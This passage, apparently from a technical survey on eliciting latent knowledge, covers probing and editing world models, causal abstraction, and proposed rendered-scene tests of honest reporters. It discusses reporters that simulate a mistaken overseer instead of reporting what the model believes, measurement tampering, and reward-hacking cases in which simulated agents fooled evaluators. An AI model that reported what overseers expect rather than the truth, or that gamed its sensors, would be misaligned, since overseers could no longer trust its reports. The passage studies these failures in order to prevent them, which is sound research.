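Brodjian and colleagues also trained models on simpler versions of Othello. The probe column shows the share of a naive guesser's error that the linear probe removes, which equals R² for Rayworld.

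| World | Linear probe | Pseudoinverse injection | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello, tokens placed next to one's own | 0.95 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| The same, and trapped tokens keep their colour | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Othello with standard placement, trapped tokens keep their colour | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
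| Standard Rayworld | 0.87 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |

Every edit fails completely in only one version of Othello, even though the probe is perfect there. Every game in that version fills the board in the same checkerboard pattern, so a token's cell determines its colour. A probe can therefore give the colours without finding anything the model has learned, and it does equally well on an untrained network. The model doesn't need to represent a token's colour separately from its location, and no training game shows what would follow if the colour were different. The same problem would arise if every training scene had a diamond on the left pedestal.

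In standard Othello, edits to the model's board state work about equally well whether or not a real game could reach the changed board. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained individual transformers on more than one version of the game and found that the versions largely shared a representation of the board, so probes fitted on one version could be used to edit the model's play in another.

Experiments ruled out several possible explanations for the failure in Rayworld. Brodjian and colleagues shaded each disc like a dome, so that the slightest movement changes every lit ray, in case the original image showed position too crudely. The linear probe's R² rose to 0.96, but the probe-based edits scored −0.09 and −0.19. They also placed five observers around the discs, in case one view left the depth too uncertain. The probe's R² rose to 0.98, but the edits still failed. Giving the Rayworld model the same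 kind of input and output as the Othello model made almost no difference either.

A different description of the scene helped much more. On a version with eight rays, Brodjian and colleagues described a disc by which rays it lit instead of by its coordinates, treating all positions that light the same rays as one category. Gradient steering rose from −0.07 to +0.59. Evenly spaced categories that ignored the rays raised it only to between +0.35 and +0.39. This suggests that the model's variables are closer to "a wide bright patch on the left" than to "a disc at these coordinates". The evidence is mixed, however, because moving each position to the centre of its category while keeping numerical coordinates brought no improvement, so some of the gain must come from asking the probe to choose a category.

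### What the inverse map writes

Editing the state at different layers roughly shows how each model computes its forecast. In Othello, the inverse map works only at the fourth and fifth layers. The model seems to build a board from the moves by that stage and then use it to compute the legal moves. When Brodjian and colleagues stopped the last two layers from using earlier moves, the model's error barely increased, but cutting off access from the fifth layer onwards clearly increased it.

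Rayworld has no such stage. The inverse map's score rises steadily from −0.23 at the input to +0.59 at the sixth layer. Passing the features at each layer straight to the output layer produces a rough version of the next frame after three layers and most of it after five. Brodjian and colleagues therefore suggest that the model never forms a two-dimensional picture of where the discs are. It may instead shift the recent frames along and gradually refine the result. On this account, the inverse map succeeds by writing a partly rendered next frame into the features, and the remaining layers finish rendering it.

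A control experiment supports this account but also weakens the inverse map as evidence about the model's ontology. Brodjian and colleagues trained a separate network, as large as the inverse map, to draw frames directly from the scene variables without using the predictor. Its drawings had an Edit Index of +0.61, slightly above the inverse map's +0.59. The predictor's forecasts are much more accurate overall, but the Edit Index alone can't distinguish a map that translates the scene into the model's variables from one that draws the picture itself.

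Running the predictor on a full video of the changed scene gave the features that the inverse map should ideally produce. Copying those features into the original run produced an index of about +0.9 from the fifth layer on. So the predictor has features for the moved disc, and its later layers respond to them correctly. At the layer where the inverse map works best, it reproduces only 34% of the variance in the features, so most of that variance seems to have little effect on the next frame.

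A successful edit also lasts for only one frame, because a transformer rereads earlier frames at each step and those frames still show the disc on its old path. In one set of 32 cases, the inverse map scored +0.61 on the edited frame and −0.63 one frame later. To make the change last, Brodjian and colleagues computed where the moved disc would have been in each earlier frame, wrote those scenes into the model one after another, and replaced the old frames with the model's own outputs. This method requires motion that is simple enough to run backwards.

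### The causal state

Why would a model that forecasts so well not use the renderer's variables? Brodjian and colleagues look for an answer in computational mechanics, a theory of how much of the past is useful for prediction. Call everything the model has received so far a history, h. Let u stand for future inputs that someone else chooses, such as where the camera will point. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state if

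P(future frames | h, u) = P(future frames | h′, u) for every allowed u.

The causal state is the smallest summary of the past that allows the best possible predictions. The renderer's scene variables are also enough for those predictions, because they determine what happens next. But they may include distinctions that never affect a frame, so the causal state can be coarser than the renderer's description but not finer.

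Suppose the ball rolls behind the cube and stops there for good, with its shadow out of view. Another video never had a ball. If the camera never moves, all later frames in both videos show a cube on a floor. The two histories are in the same causal state, although z records a ball in one and no ball in the other. A perfect predictor could treat them identically from then on, so its state might not contain the answer to "Is there a ball behind the cube?"

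To forecast doctored footage, a predictor must represent whatever determines the footage, such as how the thief altered the camera. It can drop the diamond's location if no future footage depends on it. This qualifies the argument that forecasting doctored footage requires representing the theft. In the vault, the predictor also receives possible actions, and some of those might reveal or recover the diamond, so tracking its location can help predict the footage.

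A model must keep at least the causal state, but it can keep more. In Rayworld, a probe with a hidden layer explains 97% of the variance in the scene variables, so the model hasn't discarded the discs' positions. But it also explains 95% on an untrained network, because the frames contain most of this information. The probe-based edits therefore seem to fail more because of the form of this information than because it is missing. The model can make its forecast from something like a stack of recent frames, and training it to predict does little to make it convert them into coordinates.

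### Making the model prepare for an unknown view

The definition suggests that the model is under more pressure to distinguish histories if it might have to predict the view from many places, because fewer histories then give the same predictions for every allowed u. In the hidden-ball example, the two histories would give different predictions if the camera could move to the side of the cube.

Brodjian and colleagues tested this by rendering every frame of Rayworld from a different viewpoint. The model had to form its features before it received the next viewpoint, and the step that drew the next frame could use only those features. They also trained a model whose drawing step could use the whole history after the viewpoint was known.

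| Eight-ray Rayworld | Pseudoinverse injection | Gradient steering |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed viewpoint | +0.21 | −0.07 |
| Changing viewpoints, whole history available | −0.79 | −0.61 |
| Changing viewpoints, only the prepared features available | +0.55 | +0.42 |

Both probe-based methods now succeed on numerical coordinates. Variety in the images can't explain this, because the model with the whole history received the same variety and became harder to edit. That model could look up what it needed after receiving the viewpoint. Similarly, the five fixed observers don't help because their views never change, so the model doesn't have to prepare for a new one.

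With 128 rays, the same training raised the scores only from −0.02 and −0.10 to +0.20 and +0.14, which still fails the standard above. The comparison also lacks a model with a fixed viewpoint whose drawing step can use only the prepared features. Making the whole forecast depend on one set of features might by itself encourage a more compact description of the scene. The result is nonetheless encouraging for ontology identification, because it points to a property of training that can bring a model's variables closer to the renderer's without labels.

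### Maps that can fit anything

Responding to the failures in Rayworld by trying more flexible editing methods until one works carries the opposite risk, of finding a correspondence in any network. The theory of causal abstraction defines when one system's variables correspond to another's under interventions, and its standard test uses an interchange intervention.

For example, a network could receive four items and answer whether "a equals b" has the same truth value as "c equals d". The proposed algorithm checks each equality and then compares the two results.

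1. Give the network a case in which a equals b and c differs from d. The correct answer is no.
2. Give it another case, in which a differs from b, and record the features that supposedly store "a equals b".
3. Copy those features into the run from step 1. The algorithm now has two false equalities, so its answer changes to yes.
4. Check whether the network's answer also changes to yes.

Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Features are rarely neatly separated by concept, so researchers first pass them through a reversible map, swap part of the result and map it back. They usually train this map to make the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's.

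Sutter and colleagues proved that an unrestricted map can match any network for a task to any algorithm for it. If the features differ for every input, the map can identify the exact input, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and output features that make the later layers give that answer. The network only needs to have some set of features that produces each possible answer. In the equality task, Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on networks with random weights and got over 80% interchange accuracy.

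They describe the proof's construction as an extreme form of overfitting, and the proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data. In their language task, maps failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, which is a reason to test a map on new kinds of cases.

Restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that a linear map can combine causally unrelated features into something that behaves like the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Maps restricted to rotations were safer but failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible map.

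*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also points out that agreement on every intervention doesn't determine what a network stores where. In an example from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, a circuit for the equality task stores only whether a equals b and the final answer. Those two values match exactly when c equals d, so a map that may combine them will find "c equals d" in the circuit even though it has no separate variable for it. Constructive abstraction, a stricter definition, requires each concept to have a group of low-level variables that it shares with no other concept.

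The editors in Rayworld have some protection against these problems because Brodjian and colleagues never trained them to produce the right output. An editor learns only which features accompany which scenes, so training can't steer it toward an arbitrary edit that makes later layers draw the correct frame. When pseudoinverse injection works under this restriction, as it does in standard Othello, it is good evidence that the model uses the information the probe reads. Evidence from the inverse map is more open to doubt, since a network of the same size could draw passable frames by itself.

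### Physics inside large video models

Rayworld's frames are one-dimensional and its model is small, which leaves open whether larger video models use the physical facts that probes find in them. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two families of encoders that turn video into features. They rendered videos of a single rolling ball, so they knew its speed and direction exactly. Probes could read the speed from the earliest layers, but the direction only from about a third of the way through the network.

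They then tried to change the direction by editing the features along a single probe's direction in feature space, but the average error from the target was still more than 80°, compared with 90° for directions chosen at random. So they trained a probe, removed the feature direction it used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until no probe could beat chance. This took roughly 40 to 50 rounds in the middle layers. Editing along all of these feature directions together brought the error below 0.5°.

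Joseph and colleagues conclude that the encoders don't store motion as a few reusable variables, as a physics engine would. As further evidence, the features that distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing, hardly overlap with those that give the direction of motion. For a reporter, this means a concept like "moving left" may not be stored in a single place in the model, and a probe may find only one of many copies.

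The edit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Joseph and colleagues judged it by the direction a probe decoded afterwards. The encoders they studied don't produce video, so they had no picture to compare with the renderer's. In Rayworld, pseudoinverse injection also produced exactly the desired probe reading, but the forecast didn't change to match. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* continues this work by editing VideoMAE, which is also an encoder.

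That 2026 paper keeps the encoder's weights fixed and changes its features while it runs. Checking such edits against a renderer would require a model that generates video.

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, studied three diffusion models of this kind, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a video remains. To see how a model represents an existing video, the researchers ran this process approximately backwards, from the video to the noise, and recorded the features along the way. Linear probes on the best of the three models, WAN, told physically plausible videos from implausible ones with 81% accuracy, compared with 71% for a version of V-JEPA 2. On simulated videos of a thrown ball, probes recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly and explained at least 88% of the variance in its starting velocity.

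One study tested which layers affect what video models generate by adding noise to one layer at a time and measuring how much less plausible the video became. In WAN, a linear probe could read plausibility most easily around layer 22 of 30, but noise did the most damage around layers 3 to 5. The model may establish the physics early and only later put it in a form the probe can read. Alternatively, early noise may disrupt everything computed after it, whether or not it concerns physics.

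Noise also can't show that a model uses a particular variable. That would require changing the ball's velocity in the features and checking whether the generated ball follows the new path. The simulator behind the thrown-ball videos could have supplied the correct path, but Esmati and colleagues used those videos only for probing. They also measured plausibility with their own probes, and they describe their results as correlational overall. Their experiments establish that the features contain physical information, but not that it controls the generated video.

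It is also unclear whether a diffusion model's features contain information that its output lacks. At every step, the model uses its features to compute an estimate of the finished result, so a fair test should measure what the features add to that estimate. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, ran this test on models that generate human movement, where the physics of each estimate can be calculated exactly. With equally well-tuned probes, adding a layer's features improved the prediction of balance and flight by at most 0.01. Early in the process, one model's features added about 0.08 in R², but this advantage faded as the estimate improved.

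Ghorbani also found that plausibility can be read from WAN's compressed input video after a single fixed nonlinear step. Esmati and colleagues had found that linear probes on the same input did no better than chance, and had concluded that the model itself constructs the signal. The information may instead already be in the input, in a form that a linear probe can't read.

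## An overseer who sees less than the model

Eliciting latent knowledge becomes difficult when the labels come from someone who makes mistakes that the model does not. Premise 5 is that a rendered test can reproduce this situation. Training a reporter on the renderer's record, which has the true answer for every scene, would not reproduce it. That would be ordinary supervised learning, and a good score would show only that the predictor's features contain the answer.

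Some people have proposed training on true labels from simulations as a solution to eliciting latent knowledge. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 proposals, objects that it may be too hard to build a wide range of extremely realistic simulations. A predictor trained only on cruder ones would perform worse than predictors trained on the real world, and a reporter that translates honestly in simulation might not do so on real footage. Learned simulators wouldn't help, because someone would first have to elicit their latent knowledge. The renderer's record is therefore more useful for evaluating a reporter than for training it.

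### The two-camera test

Nobody appears to have run the following experiment. It uses the room with the ball and cube, and the question is "Is there a ball in the room?" The overseer sees only the latest frame from the front camera. The predictor also receives video from a dim, noisy camera on the ceiling. It must forecast the next front-camera frame, and it receives a signal whenever that camera is about to move to the side of the room. The side view shows what is behind the cube, so tracking hidden objects helps the predictor forecast.

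The experimenter renders 10,000 scenes of four kinds:

| Scenes | What the room contains | Overseer's answer | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | A ball in plain view | Yes | Yes |
| 4,500 | No ball | No | No |
| 500 | A ball completely behind the cube | No | Yes |
| 500 | No ball, but a flat board painted to look like one from the front | Yes | No |

The overseer is a short program that answers yes if it finds a ball-shaped patch in the front frame. It is right about the first 9,000 scenes and wrong about the last 1,000. The predictor trains on unlabelled videos of all four kinds, but the reporter trains only on the 9,000 easy scenes, using the overseer's labels. Restricting the reporter to easy scenes plays the same role as letting a weak AI operate the vault. The experimenter decides which kinds of scene to render for training, but uses the record only to score the answers.

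The hard scenes include both hidden balls and painted boards so that giving the same answer every time doesn't score well. If all 1,000 contained a hidden ball, a reporter that output "yes" whenever the ceiling video looked unusual would get a perfect score.

Suppose the predictor is right about all the easy scenes but only 800 of the hard ones, because the ceiling camera is so poor. Three reporters could then come out of training with perfect scores on the easy scenes:

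| Reporter | 9,000 easy scenes | 800 hard scenes, predictor right | 200 hard scenes, predictor wrong | All 1,000 hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Human simulator | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reporter that analyses the ceiling video itself | 100% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

An honest reporter should score about 80% on the hard scenes because it passes on the predictor's mistakes. A reporter that scored 95% would have contradicted the predictor in at least 150 scenes, which means it was doing its own inference. This is possible because a predictor's features can preserve much of the raw video, including details that the predictor has misread.

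Overall accuracy hides most of these differences. Across all 10,000 scenes, the direct translator scores 98%, the human simulator 90% and the independent reporter 99.5%. Ranking them this way would wrongly put the independent reporter first and make the human simulator look only slightly worse than the direct translator, which is the honest reporter. The experimenter should also score hidden balls and painted boards separately. A reporter that translated honestly for hidden balls but copied the overseer's answers for painted boards would score about 40% on the hard scenes and might be mistaken for a generally weak reporter.

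This design differs from the vault, where people see the same footage as the predictor but understand less of it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, count both situations as cases of latent knowledge, meaning knowledge of something latent for whoever asks the question. One of their examples is a drone that sends its operator laser distance measurements the operator can't interpret. An experimenter could reproduce this by giving the overseer the ceiling video with its pixels in a fixed scrambled order, so that the overseer would have all the information but no program for reading it.

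### Truth and belief

The renderer records the true value of each variable, but the goal of ontology identification is to find what the model believes. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the variable's actual value, and honest if it is the most probable value according to the agent's model of the world, given what the agent has observed.

They illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the linesmen wrongly signal offside and he follows them, his call is honest but false. Another referee has perfect linesmen but believes someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct signal. His call is also honest but false, but this time the error is in his model of the world.

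A predictor can be wrong for the same two reasons. The ceiling video may not contain enough information, which would show up in the best achievable score, or the predictor may have misinterpreted it. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide when neither problem arises, meaning that the observations determine the answer with certainty and the agent performs close enough to the optimum in every variation of its environment. The agent's probabilities are then close to the correct ones. Since the correct probability of the true answer is 1, that answer remains the agent's best guess as long as the agent's probability for it is off by less than a half. The proof also assumes that the agent's answers affect nothing except its score.

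Brightening the ceiling camera and training the predictor for longer could help meet these conditions, but the experiment needs the predictor to make some mistakes. If it made none, the record of the scene would serve as a record of its beliefs, but the experimenter couldn't tell whether a reporter was copying those beliefs or working out the answers independently.

The predictor's beliefs therefore need a separate measurement. Among the signs of knowledge that Christiano and colleagues list is that the model's output has a much lower loss in the real world than it would have if the other answer were true. A renderer makes this easy to calculate:

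1. Take a scene with the ball behind the cube, and signal to the predictor that the front camera is about to move to the side.
2. Save the predictor's forecast of the side view.
3. Render the side view twice, once from z as it is and once with the ball removed.
4. See which rendering the forecast matches better. If it is the one with the ball, the predictor believes that the ball is there.

The forecast can also show how confident the predictor is. If training minimises squared error, the best forecast is an average of the possible frames, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one pixel would have brightness 0.8 with the ball and 0.2 without it, and the forecast is 0.62. The implied probability of a ball is (0.62 − 0.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0.2) = 70%, so the honest answer is yes. A real predictor would only approximate this average, so the experimenter should combine many pixels. The experimenter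 should also check on other scenes that balls appear about 70% of the time when the forecast implies 70%.

A weakness of this measurement is that the predictor might compute whether there is a ball only after it receives the signal that the camera will move. The features that the reporter reads before the signal would then lack the answer, and an honest reporter would get the blame for failing to report it. In Rayworld, the two-disc world, Brodjian and colleagues made one model form its features before it received the next viewpoint. The same restriction would help here.

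With a belief recorded for each scene, the experimenter can score a reporter by how often it agrees with the predictor. This is a stricter test than comparing accuracies. A reporter and a predictor that are both right about 80% of the hard scenes might make the same 200 mistakes and always agree, or make completely different mistakes and agree on only 60%. The 200 scenes that the predictor gets wrong help identify an independent reporter but not a human simulator, because with only two possible answers, the predictor and the overseer give the same wrong one.

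### When training can't separate two reporters

The main theorem of Friedl and colleagues concerns the step from easy scenes to hard ones. They describe the agent's situation with a causal influence diagram, a graph of causes and effects that also marks which variables are decisions and which are rewards. In the two-camera test, Y is whether there is a ball, D is the reporter's answer and E is the overseer's. Compare two goals that training might instil:

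U = 1 if D is the most probable value of Y given what the agent observes, otherwise 0

Ũ = 1 if D = E, otherwise 0.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and every question refers clearly to one of them.
- The evaluator rewards the answers that it considers most likely. It makes no mistakes in the training situations, but would make some elsewhere.
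- Training is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in all the training situations. As far as the developers know, any of them could be the result.

Training may then produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of one that answers honestly. Since the evaluator is always right during training, U and Ũ reward the same behaviour there. An agent that pursues Ũ everywhere is therefore optimal in training, and the indifference assumption allows training to produce it. This agent, which is the human simulator in the two-camera test, gives the evaluator's answer even where the evaluator would be wrong.

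The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption, because developers who have no grounds to rule out either agent can't be certain of getting the honest one. The theorem gives no probability that training goes wrong, and gradient descent may in practice favour one kind of reporter. An experimenter could estimate this by training 100 reporters from different random starting weights and counting how many behave like each row of the table. The theorem is useful because it states the conditions exactly and shows that they cause trouble even when nobody has to translate between ontologies.

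Friedl and colleagues also prove the stronger result that every optimal agent simulates the evaluator if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. A small number of systematic errors can therefore do more harm than a larger number of random ones. Suppose the overseer labels all 10,000 scenes and the reporter trains on them. The human simulator matches every label, while the direct translator matches only 9,200: the 9,000 easy ones and the 200 hard ones where the predictor makes the same mistake as the overseer. If the overseer instead mislabelled a random tenth of the easy scenes, and the reporter trained only on those scenes, neither reporter could predict the errors and both would match about 90% of the labels.

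These results apply to training that rewards only behaviour. Developers who reward or penalise what happens inside the reporter can reward two agents differently even when their answers are the same. Friedl and colleagues leave the use of interpretability methods for feedback to future work.

### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues had already tried better labels and penalties on the reporter's internal computation. They treat research as a game in which one player proposes a training strategy and another describes a case where it would fail. The case can be unlikely as long as it is possible, because they want a strategy that works in the worst case. Experiments with rendered images can add evidence about how often a failure occurs in networks people actually train. The experiments described here are all designs.

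One strategy takes labels from someone who knows more than the overseer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then labels the result. Suppose the vault's camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits one of them, while an observer checks three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer gets the label wrong. The counterexample to this strategy is a reporter that reasons as a person would, but much more thoroughly, and checks all hundred flaws. It matches the operator's labels but misses an attack that relies on physics nobody knows.

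An experimenter can stage this by rendering, say, twenty ways of hiding or faking a ball. The experimenter labels some of them correctly, as the operator would, tests the reporter on the rest, and varies how many are labelled. A more thorough overseer would find a new hiding place behind the same cube, so reproducing the counterexample requires withheld tricks that involve something missing from the overseer's program altogether, such as mirrors.

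People could also use AI assistants to improve their understanding until they can label harder cases. Christiano and colleagues object that training a network by gradient descent may be a more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than anything resembling human science. A renderer can't easily reproduce that situation, because a programmer already understood everything in the scene.

A known renderer can reproduce a simpler version of the problem, in which the labels come from a series of increasingly good overseers and the hope is that the reporter extrapolates to the truth. The Alignment Research Center warns that the reporter could instead learn to imitate an overseer who is slightly better than any in training. An experimenter could train on overseers with one to four cameras, then test on balls that even a fifth camera can't see. The experimenter would vary the number of cameras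 that the best training overseer has.

### Penalties on the reporter

A penalty on complexity favours the direct translator only if translating is simpler than simulating the overseer. Christiano and colleagues point out that this may not hold for a large predictor. The two-camera test as described is already a bad case for this penalty, because its overseer just looks for a ball-shaped patch, which is probably simpler than decoding a predictor's features.

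For a fairer trial, the experimenter could write an overseer that infers unseen objects from shadows and reflections, and vary how complicated it is compared with the translation. The experimenter can measure this by finding the smallest network that imitates the overseer and the smallest that reproduces the predictor's measured beliefs. If the penalty works as intended, honest reporters should become more common as the network that imitates the overseer grows larger than the other.

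A penalty on computation time relies on the predictor having already done the difficult inference. The direct translator looks up the result, while the human simulator has to reason from the footage again. The penalty can fail because this reasoning may be easy on the training scenes. Making the reasoning extremely hard doesn't help either, because if working out the answer meant breaking a code, both the predictor and the overseer would fail.

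A useful training set would therefore contain problems that the predictor has solved but that take the overseer a lot of work. For example, the overseer might have to match shadows to objects behind a screen. A program that tries every matching checks 120 possibilities for five objects and 40,320 for eight, so the number of objects is what the experiment should vary. The reporter might still learn a faster way to imitate the overseer, since clever matching methods don't try every possibility. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this strategy than about the earlier ones, and say they can't rule out a dataset that would make it work.

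Another penalty uses the order of the predictor's computation. The predicted video comes last, so a reporter that depends on it is suspect. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen tears much later. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft, whereas the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will tear. The experimenter would penalise reporters for using late results and also for their own computation, since a reporter could otherwise avoid the first penalty by repeating all of the predictor's work from the inputs.

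The counterexample reverses the order of events, so the thief makes the tampering undetectable before deciding whether to steal. This settles what people will believe before the truth is settled, so a reporter can save time by giving the answer people will believe.

Renderers are well suited to this test because the experimenter controls when everything happens. Let T_b be the frame after which the overseer's final answer can no longer change, and T_y the frame after which the true answer can no longer change. The experimenter varies T_b − T_y. The penalty should favour the direct translator when this difference is positive and the human simulator when it is negative. The test assumes that the predictor works through events roughly in order, which the experimenter would have to check.

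Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator depends on details of one predictor's features, while a human simulator only has to find the video in those features. Their counterexample is a reporter that checks whether it has the predictor it expects, gives nonsense if not, and otherwise simulates a person. An experimenter could train twenty predictors on the same rendered videos from different random weights, and vary how many of them the penalty uses. The experimenter can calculate the penalty without the record, then use the record to tell which kind of reporter results.

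### Consistency across scenes

A human simulator may give answers that are plausible individually but odd when compared. Christiano and colleagues describe two nearly identical situations, with obvious tampering in one and undetectable tampering in the other. A reporter that mentions only the obvious tampering is probably predicting what a person would notice.

The Alignment Research Center discusses a version that requires the reporter's answers to change smoothly. A thief raises a screen that shows a film of the diamond, first in 1 second, then in 0.5 seconds, then in 0.25 seconds and so on. A camera that takes 30 frames a second leaves 0.033 seconds between frames, so the sixth attempt, at 0.031 seconds, could fall between two frames and escape notice. The theft is almost the same as in the fifth attempt, but the human simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe".

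A small change is hard to define. Comparing the predictor's features may be misleading because a predictor could store information as something like a list of sentences, where adding "not" barely alters the list but makes it describe a very different world. Small physical changes can also have large effects later, such as when a slightly faster ball clears an obstacle.

With a known renderer, the experimenter can measure changes in z directly, which isn't possible in the real problem. One test would move the ball behind the cube in small steps, so that 10%, 5%, 1% and then none of it is visible, and see whether the reporter's answer changes at the last step. Using distances in z to train the reporter would make the problem too easy, since z isn't available outside the renderer. The experimenter can instead train with distances between the predictor's features, and use z to measure how often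 those distances are misleading.

A similar idea is to reward reporters whose answers differ between scenes that look the same to the overseer. A human simulator can't pass because it gives both scenes the same answer. But a reporter could pass by using irrelevant details of the predictor's state to choose answers at random. Comparing its answers with the record reveals this. Suppose the scenes in each pair have identical front views, but only one has a hidden ball. A reporter that tosses a fair coin for each scene gives different answers in half the pairs, but gets both answers right in only a quarter.

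Christiano and colleagues expect that some dishonest reporter can satisfy any consistency check, because otherwise the check would be enough to determine the truth. They leave open whether passing the check dishonestly would take more computation than translating honestly. The experimenter can study this by increasing the number of scenes compared at once and measuring how large a dishonest reporter has to be to pass.

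### Modelling the overseer's mistakes

The strategies so far are meant to stop the reporter from copying a mistaken overseer. Another option is to work out what the overseer believed when giving each piece of feedback. Lang and Forré develop this approach in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They want to learn what a person values, and they ask when the cases that person has judged are enough to infer those values.

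They assume that a person judges behaviour by its features. Each feature has a true strength, a strength that the person believes it has, and a value to the person. Then

true value of a behaviour = sum of (true strength × value)

feedback = sum of (believed strength × value).

If the experimenter knows the believed strengths, the feedback gives a set of equations for the unknown values. In one of their examples, someone evaluates pieces of computer code and believes the following:

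| Code | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

D contains a vulnerability that the person hasn't noticed. The feedback on these four pieces determines the values of the other three features but not the value of vulnerabilities, because the first column is all zeros. An AI system trained on this feedback could learn to treat vulnerabilities as good.

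Adding code E, which has a vulnerability that the person does notice, removes the ambiguity even though the person is still wrong about D. E's row is (1, 0, 0, 1). If D gets a score of +1 and E gets −4, then validity is worth +1 and a vulnerability −5. The experimenter can then correct D's score to its true value, −5 + 1 = −4.

More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the true feature strengths of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the believed strengths in the cases judged. The person doesn't have to understand every case, as long as the cases, as the person understands them, cover all the combinations of features that can occur. Prior knowledge can reduce the number of cases needed. For example, if the experimenter knows that the values of two features are always equal in size and opposite in sign, finding one gives the other.

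This result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, where perfect labels on easy scenes weren't enough, because the two concern different unknowns. Lang and Forré assume the experimenter already knows the true features of every behaviour and what the person believes in every case, and needs to find only the person's values. In the two-camera test, the unknown is whether there is a ball. Feedback on visible balls could show that the overseer likes balls, and the experimenter would then know that a low score for a room with a hidden ball reflects the overseer's mistake. But finding out which rooms contain hidden balls would still require an honest reporter.

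In a rendered test, the experimenter writes the overseer's program and so knows exactly what the overseer believes. Nobody has such a program for a real person. Lang and Forré relax the requirement for an exact model of the overseer's beliefs. They allow any model that can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can, provided that the feedback also leaves no ambiguity in the larger model. They suggest building one from the internal features of large pretrained models, but present this as a preliminary proposal and haven't tested it.

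### What experimenters have run

People have already misjudged rendered scenes. Lang and Forré recount an early case from Amodei and colleagues in 2017, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. In 2024 work by Cloud and colleagues, a simulated overseer couldn't tell whether an AI system had reached a diamond or a ghost, and the system learned to approach the ghost.

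These cases support premise 5 by showing that, in a simulation, an overseer's limited view can produce the wrong training signal. But both experiments trained systems to act and didn't train a reporter to answer questions, so they don't show whether a reporter would have revealed the mistake.

The closest benchmark to the two-camera test comes from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). Measurement tampering means interfering with sensors so that they show a good outcome that hasn't happened. The task is to separate real successes from tampering in cases where all the measurements look good. Friedl and colleagues hope for more benchmarks like this one. Its datasets use text, so they have no images or scene variables to compare with a model's features.

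A version with images would be a small extension of the two-camera design. The room could have three sensors that each report whether a ball is present: a front camera, a pressure plate and a light beam. In some scenes, all three report a ball because one is there. In others, there is no ball, but a painted board looks like one on camera, a weight presses the plate and a rod blocks the beam. The experimenter would vary how many of the three sensors ever give a false report in the training scenes.

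The record would also need to include the reason each sensor gave its reading. This is close to what Christiano and colleagues say they ultimately care about, whether a scene looks normal for the normal reason. They list ways it might not: the camera's detectors might fail, the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, or the data might not come from the camera at all. A renderer can draw a picture placed in front of the lens as it would any other object. But if someone replaces the image file after rendering, x = g(z) no longer holds, and z alone would not show this, so the experimenter would have to record the replacement as an additional variable.

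## What each check takes from the renderer

Premise 6 is that a method that passes on rendered scenes will also work where there is no renderer. Nobody can check this directly in the cases that matter most, because marking the answers would require the missing record. But we can still work out which parts of a test would break without a renderer. A renderer supplies the five things in the table below. The last column assumes that an experimenter without a renderer still has unlimited photographs and videos, with human labels for every scene that people can judge.

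| What the renderer supplies | What fails without it | Would unlimited photographs restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| True labels for training probes | Probes learn the labellers' mistakes | Partly: random mistakes average out, but shared ones remain |
| A complete list of variables | Nobody can tell that a variable is missing | Only if the gap causes errors that people can see |
| Images of the same scene with one thing changed | There is no correct image to compare with an edited forecast | Only for changes that happen in the world |
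| A known distribution of scenes | A low score could be due to the images or to the model | Nearly, for facts that people can label |
| A true score for choosing layers, step sizes and methods | Another score may pick a setting that fails | Only for scenes that people can label |

### Labels, matched pairs and known odds

Brodjian and colleagues fitted their probes on about 1.2 million pairs of features and recorded scenes. People would struggle to label that many photographs, but systematic errors in their labels would be a bigger problem. If their estimates of the ball's distance have a typical random error of 50 centimetres, the average of 100 independent estimates has a typical error of only 5 centimetres, and a probe does much of this averaging when it fits thousands of scenes. But if everyone also judges distances 20% too short, the probe will learn to output 2.4 metres for a ball 3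 metres away, however many photographs it trains on, and a test set labelled by the same people wouldn't reveal the mistake.

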